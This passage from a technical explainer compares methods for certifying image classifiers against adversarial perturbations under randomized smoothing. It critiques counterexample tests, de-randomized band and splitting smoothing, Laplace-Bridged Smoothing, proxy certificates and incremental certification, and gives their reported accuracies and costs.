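| σ = 3 | 182 of 2,066 (8.81%) | 8 of 2,113 (0.38%) |
| σ = 5 | 273 of 1,606 (17.00%) | 54 of 2,109 (2.56%) |
| σ = 7 | 220 of 1,042 (21.11%) | 99 of 2,066 (4.79%) |

Voráček and Hein could not reproduce the result. They objected that a bare majority in a sample doesn't establish which class g returns, and that someone who tries enough candidates will eventually find one where the sample majority is wrong by chance.

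Suppose the correct class has 60 percent of the votes at every variant, so that g is right at all of them. A majority vote of 100 copies still goes to the wrong class about 1.7 percent of the time, so about 17 of 1,000 variants would look like counterexamples. Even with 10,000 copies, if the correct class has only 51.5 percent of the votes at every variant, there is about a three in four chance that at least one of the 1,000 variants produces a wrong majority.

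The number of successes in the table fell at every noise level when the researchers used more copies, which also suggests that the successes were due to chance. If g really returned another class at a variant, a larger sample would confirm this more reliably. A larger sample also tends to give a larger certified radius, so more variants should count. The single success at σ = 1 with 10,000 copies would prove little even if it were real, because α = 0.001 allows for up to two false certificates on average among 2,115 images. Some of the 99 successes at σ = 7 may be genuine, but the test can't distinguish them from those caused by unlucky sampling.

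The latest version of the paper, from September 2024, uses the same test and doesn't mention Voráček and Hein's objections. It does list as a limitation that the researchers did not study how the success rate relates to the failure probability of smoothing.

A sound test would separate the search from the proof. The attacker can search in any way, using votes from small samples, and then choose one candidate inside the certified radius. The test then draws fresh noisy copies of that candidate and computes a lower confidence bound on the other class's probability. If the bound exceeds one half, the candidate is a counterexample at the chosen confidence level. With 100,000 copies and a failure probability of 0.001, the other class needs about 50,500 votes. When no class has a majority, PREDICT can confirm a counterexample if it is run on fresh noise.

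If the attacker tests several candidates in this way, the attacker must divide the failure probability among them. This raises the number of votes required only slightly. With 1,000 candidates, each needs about 50,750 votes out of 100,000 instead of 50,500. The search itself needs no correction, because the fresh votes don't depend on how the attacker found the candidate.

Voráček and Hein's one-dimensional example easily meets this standard. At the input 0, about 54,000 of the 100,000 votes went against the certified class. Anyone who repeats the certification gets the same false radius, which shows that the fault lies in the method. A single confirmed counterexample to an ordinary certificate could instead be the result of unlucky sampling by CERTIFY. Ruling that out would require repeating the certification with fresh noise or finding more false certificates than α can explain.

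Khilji and colleagues met a similar standard when they confirmed the 12 false radii in AuditVotes, the system that discards some of its noisy copies. They chose the images without looking at the model's output, searched for perturbations, and then drew fresh, independent samples for each original and perturbed image. In all 12 cases, the confidence bounds showed that the classes differed and that the perturbation was shorter than the claimed radius. The probability that any of these findings is wrong is at most 0.001. The perturbations were 86 to 99 percent as long as the lower confidence bound on the claimed radius, so a test without such bounds could easily have misjudged them.

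## Can the sampling be avoided, and what replaces it?

Sampling can be avoided if the noise can take only a few values. A computer can then run the base classifier f on every possible noisy copy and count the votes exactly. Noise still defines the smoothed classifier g, but the certificate no longer has a failure probability α, and the deployed system gives the same answer every time. Gaussian noise on an image takes far too many values for this. Other methods reduce the sampling, but some weaken the guarantee.

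### Counting every vote

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks*, defend against stickers like the one on the stop sign, which certificates for short perturbations don't cover. Their adversary may change the pixels inside one m-by-m square in any way. They run f on a vertical band of the image, s columns wide, with the rest blanked out, instead of adding noise. An image w columns wide has w such bands, because a band that runs over the right edge continues on the left. Computing g therefore takes only w runs of f, or 32 for a CIFAR-10 image.

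The square overlaps at most m + s − 1 bands. In the worst case, the votes from all of those bands move from the leading class to the runner-up, and the lead shrinks by 2(m + s − 1). With a 5 by 5 sticker and bands of four columns, the adversary controls at most 8 votes. If "stop sign" wins by 25 votes to 7, it still wins by at least 17 to 15 after any such attack.

On CIFAR-10, Levine and Feizi certified 57.6 percent of images against 5 by 5 squares without sampling, using a classifier that was right on 83.8 percent of unaltered images. On ImageNet, they certified 13.9 percent against 42 by 42 squares. An earlier defence against changes to scattered pixels needed sampling because it showed the base classifier f a random 45 of the 784 pixels in a handwritten digit, and there are about 4 × 10⁷³ ways to choose them.

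### Splitting noise

*Improved, Deterministic Smoothing for L_1 Certified Robustness* (Levine and Feizi, 2021) computes g exactly for perturbations measured by the ℓ1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes to all pixels. Every number in the image lies between 0 and 1. For each one, the method draws a threshold between 0 and 2λ, where λ is chosen by the designer and is here at least ½. A threshold below 1 cuts the range from 0 to 1 into two pieces, and f receives the midpoint of the piece that contains the pixel's value. For example, with a threshold of 0.4, the values 0.30 and 0.35 both become 0.2, while 0.50 becomes 0.7. If the threshold is 1 or more, f receives 0.5 whatever the pixel's value.

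A perturbation changes what f receives for pixel i only if the threshold falls between the old value and the new one, which has probability |δᵢ|/2λ. By the union bound, the probability that anything in f's input changes is at most ‖δ‖₁/2λ. No class's vote share can change by more than that, so g returns the same class as long as

‖δ‖₁ < λ( p_A − p_B )

The union bound doesn't require the thresholds to be independent. Levine and Feizi therefore draw a single random number and get each pixel's threshold by adding a fixed offset to it, starting again from 0 when the sum passes 2λ. Image files store pixel values in steps of 1/255, so only 255 × 2λ values of the random number need checking. The highest noise level they tested, λ ≈ 6.06, requires 3,091 runs of f. With independent thresholds on a CIFAR-10 image, the number of combinations would have more than 10,000 digits.

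The developer draws the offsets from a pseudorandom generator once, before training, and stores them with the classifier. They are part of the definition of g, as σ is in Gaussian smoothing, and the guarantee holds for any choice of offsets. When Levine and Feizi repeated their experiments with three sets of offsets, the best certified accuracies differed by less than 0.65 percentage points.

They compared the method with a sampled one that adds uniform noise and uses 100,000 copies at 99.9 percent confidence. On CIFAR-10, the best certified accuracies were:

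| ℓ1 radius | Uniform noise, sampled | Splitting noise, exact |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 71.1% | 72.3% |
| 2.0 | 47.1% | 51.3% |
| 4.0 | 27.1% | 36.5% |

At the highest noise level, computing a certificate took 0.41 seconds instead of 13.44. Some of the gain in accuracy comes from knowing p_A and p_B exactly, since the leading class no longer needs a proven majority. At high noise levels, more of the gain comes from the noise itself, because f only has to learn to ignore the value 0.5 instead of a wide range of meaningless values.

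An ℓ1 radius of 4 lets the adversary change the image by a total of 1,020 brightness steps, spread in any way. But a perturbation spread evenly over all 3,072 numbers reaches this limit at a Euclidean length of only 0.072, so the method is a poor substitute for a Gaussian certificate against perturbations that change every pixel slightly.

### Why Gaussian noise needs sampling

Rounding the Gaussian noise to whole brightness steps, as Voráček and Hein do, leaves a finite number of noisy copies. But each of the 3,072 numbers gets an independent noise value with hundreds of possibilities, so there are still far too many copies to check.

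Using one random number for all pixels doesn't work when the noise is added to the image. Levine and Feizi show this with two inputs, (0.8, 0.2) and (0.6, 0.4). Let f return class 1 if the first number exceeds the second by more than 0.4. Adding the same random number to both leaves their difference unchanged, so every noisy copy of the first input gets class 1 and no copy of the second does. The inputs are only 0.4 apart in the ℓ1 norm, and with independent uniform noise of the same size the vote share could have changed by at most 0.4. The example also works with a shared Gaussian number, because the noisy copies of each input lie on a line, and the two lines are parallel and never overlap.

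Gaussian votes can be computed exactly for some simple base classifiers. Levine and Feizi cite work by Weber and colleagues that does this for nearest-neighbour classifiers. They also cite a deterministic method for Euclidean perturbations by Kao and colleagues, which requires computation that grows exponentially with the dimension. To make it practical, Kao and colleagues smooth only a small inner layer of the network and limit the sensitivity of the earlier layers by other means. They considered it unlikely to scale to ImageNet.

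### Laplace-Bridged Smoothing

Lin and colleagues keep the Gaussian noise but replace the 100,000 noisy runs of the network with a calculation, which they call Laplace-Bridged Smoothing. It starts with one run on the clean image and then makes these approximations:

1. Treat all layers except the last as a linear function around x, using their derivatives at x.
2. Treat the weights of the last layer as Gaussian random numbers, to represent the uncertainty left after training.
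3. Treat the resulting class scores as Gaussian, with the clean image's scores as their averages.
4. Convert the scores to class probabilities and approximate their distribution by a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over lists of probabilities that add up to 1.

The procedure then draws 100,000 lists from the Dirichlet distribution, which takes much less compute than running the network. It counts how often the leading class has the highest probability in the list, computes a Clopper–Pearson bound from the count, and puts this bound into the usual radius formula.

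A failure probability therefore remains. Lin and colleagues call it η and set it to 0.001. It covers only the error from sampling the Dirichlet distribution. If the leading class wins more often under that distribution than among real noisy copies, the bound can exceed p_A, however many lists the procedure draws.

Lin and colleagues prove that the error of the fourth approximation is small when the scores vary little. But their bound on the error contains a constant that the procedure never computes, and the procedure doesn't reduce the radius to allow for the error. The theorem doesn't cover the earlier approximations. The first is reasonable only for small noise, but at σ = 0.5 the noise on a CIFAR-10 image has a length of about 28. The second adds randomness that isn't in the definition of g, whose base classifier has fixed weights.

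Their own results suggest that these errors are large. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5, they compared the two procedures on networks trained without noise:

| Procedure | Certified accuracy at radius 0 | At radius 0.5 | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERTIFY | 8.4% | 0.8% | 9.8 |
| Laplace-Bridged Smoothing | 85.4% | 81.1% | 0.7 |

The paper presents this as an improvement in certified accuracy, but both procedures are meant to compute a lower bound on the same p_A. With 100,000 copies, CERTIFY detects almost every real majority, so the correct class can have had a majority on only about 8 percent of the images. Laplace-Bridged Smoothing reported a majority for the correct class on 85 percent. Its lower bound must have been higher than the true p_A on roughly three quarters of the images, although the stated failure probability is 0.1 percent.

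A likely explanation is that the third approximation centres the scores on those of the clean image. The procedure then mostly reproduces f's answer at x, which is usually correct for an ordinary network. The high certified accuracies therefore aren't evidence that g is robust.

The reported speedup of 494 times compares 691 seconds with 1.4 seconds per CIFAR-10 image on a Raspberry Pi 4, a small single-board computer. The 691 seconds is for 100,000 runs of SqueezeNet, a compact network. On a data-centre graphics card, the speedup was about 14 times on CIFAR-10 and 11 times on ImageNet. In the same comparison, Voráček's betting method, which still samples the votes that define g, took 1.2 seconds per CIFAR-10 image. For a developer with a graphics card, the betting method seems a much better way to save time.

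### Proxy certificates

Zargarbashi and colleagues openly weaken the guarantee to reduce computation. Their system picks a label by majority vote over 50 noisy copies of the input. It then runs a quick test, the proxy certificate, which adds noise to the input once more and approves the label if f's score for that label is above a threshold.

To set the threshold, the developer collects a few hundred unlabelled images like those the system will receive and runs CERTIFY on each at a fixed radius r. Only images that fail this test can lead to a false approval, meaning the system approves a label the adversary has changed. The developer chooses the lowest threshold at which the proxy approves few enough of the failed images.

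The number allowed follows from the half-space formula. To keep false approvals under attack below a rate α, the rate on noisy copies of unattacked images must stay below

Φ( Φ⁻¹(α) − r/σ )

For α = 0.05, r = 0.25 and σ = 0.5, this is 1.6 percent. With 500 calibration images and a small correction for the finite sample size, the proxy may approve at most seven images that CERTIFY rejected.

The resulting guarantee is marginal, meaning it holds on average over future inputs. Suppose a system receives 1,000 traffic signs, of which 50 are covered in snow, and an adversary can change the label of every snowy sign but no others. A proxy that approves all 1,000 labels makes 50 false approvals, or 5 percent, which satisfies the guarantee even though the proxy fails on every snowy sign. With α = 0.05, CERTIFY would give each snowy sign at most a 5 percent chance of a false certificate, so the expected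 number among the 50 would be at most 2.5.

The average also covers the choice of calibration images, so an unlucky set can produce a rate above 5 percent. In one ImageNet experiment, the rate was 5.8 percent. CERTIFY's own sampling errors during calibration can add up to 0.1 percentage points. The guarantee also requires the unaltered inputs to come from the same distribution as the calibration images, so it may not hold in winter if the system was calibrated in summer.

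The proof also assumes that CERTIFY's certificates hold for the deployed label. But they hold for g, and the deployed system takes its label from a vote over 50 copies, which can differ from g's label inside a valid radius.

On ImageNet with σ = 0.5, Zargarbashi and colleagues measured the share of images with a correct label and a certificate:

| Radius | CERTIFY, 2,000 runs per image | Proxy, 51 runs per image |
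|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 56.1% | 48.5% |
| 0.25 | 53.6% | 41.7% |
| 0.50 | 47.6% | 28.0% |
| 0.75 | 41.1% | none |

At radius 0.75, the formula allows a rate of only 0.08 percent, which a few hundred calibration images can't establish. The paper also reports a 1,950-fold speedup that excludes the 50 runs for the label. The speedup is 39-fold when those runs are included.

The errors were unevenly distributed. On CIFAR-10 at radius 0.12, the proxy approved 2.8 percent of all images against CERTIFY's verdict. These errors made up 6 percent of its approvals overall and 12 percent of its approvals of cats. Some of these images may be robust anyway. When the researchers attacked CIFAR-10 images with perturbations of up to 0.25, they measured a false-approval rate of only 0.3 percent.

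An operator can also run CERTIFY whenever the proxy does not certify an input. On ImageNet this took about 520 runs per image at radius 0 and 1,510 at radius 0.5, instead of 2,000. The combined guarantee is still marginal. Zargarbashi and colleagues recommend proxies for uses that can tolerate a known error rate, such as auditing large datasets or deciding which inputs need the slower test.

### Certifying a modified network

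Developers often compress a network before deployment, such as by storing its weights with fewer bits. The compressed network is a new base classifier with its own g, so the old certificates don't apply to it. *Incremental Randomized Smoothing Certification* (Ugare, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) reuses the old votes instead of certifying the new network from scratch.

They run the compressed network on some of the same noisy copies and count how often it disagrees with the original. From this count they compute an upper confidence bound ζ on the probability of disagreement. If p_L is the old lower bound, the leading class has a probability of at least p_L − ζ under the new network, and the new radius is

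R = σ Φ⁻¹( p_L − ζ )

This saves samples because the two networks rarely disagree, and a probability near zero takes fewer samples to estimate than one near one half. Suppose σ = 0.5 and the original network gave the leading class 80,000 of 100,000 votes, which certifies a radius of 0.414. If the compressed network disagrees on one of 1,000 copies, ζ is about 0.009 and the new radius is 0.398. Certifying the compressed network from scratch with 1,000 copies and the same share of votes would give a radius of about 0.354. This advantage disappears when the vote is nearly unanimous, and the procedure then switches to ordinary certification.

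Sampling error can make the old bound too high or ζ too low. Ugare and colleagues allow each error a probability of 0.001, so by the union bound each new certificate has 99.8 percent confidence, even though both estimates use the same noisy copies. An old bound that is too high affects every compressed version derived from it. If ten versions of a network are certified at one image, the probability that at least one certificate is false is therefore at most 0.001 + 10 × 0.001, or 1.1 percent.

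With weights stored in 8 bits and σ = 1, Ugare and colleagues cut the time to certify 500 CIFAR-10 images from 2.91 hours to 0.71 while reaching the same average radius. On ImageNet, the speedup was only 1.24 to 1.33 times. These figures exclude the time to certify the original network. When the researchers removed 20 percent of an ImageNet network's weights, its predictions differed from the original's more often, and at two of the three noise levels the method was slower than certifying the new network from scratch.

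### Comparison of the methods

| Method | What is random | What the guarantee is about | Cost per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERTIFY | The noisy copies drawn for the certificate | g at this input, for Euclidean perturbations; failure probability 0.1% | About 100,000 runs of f |
| Band smoothing (Levine and Feizi) | Nothing | g at this input, for any change inside one small square | One run per image column; 32 on CIFAR-10 |
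| Splitting noise (Levine and Feizi) | Nothing, once the offsets are fixed | g at this input, for ℓ1 perturbations | Up to about 3,100 runs in the CIFAR-10 tests |
| Laplace-Bridged Smoothing (Lin and colleagues) | Draws from the Dirichlet distribution | The approximating distribution; no proven bound on p_A | One run, its derivatives and 100,000 cheap draws |
| Proxy certificate (Zargarbashi and colleagues) | The calibration images, the future input and the noise | The average rate of false approvals, at most about 5% | 51 runs, after CERTIFY on a few hundred calibration images |
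| Incremental certification (Ugare and colleagues) | The noisy copies behind the old bound and ζ | The modified network's g at this input; failure probability 0.2% | 5 to 50% of the original runs in the main tests, after one full certification |
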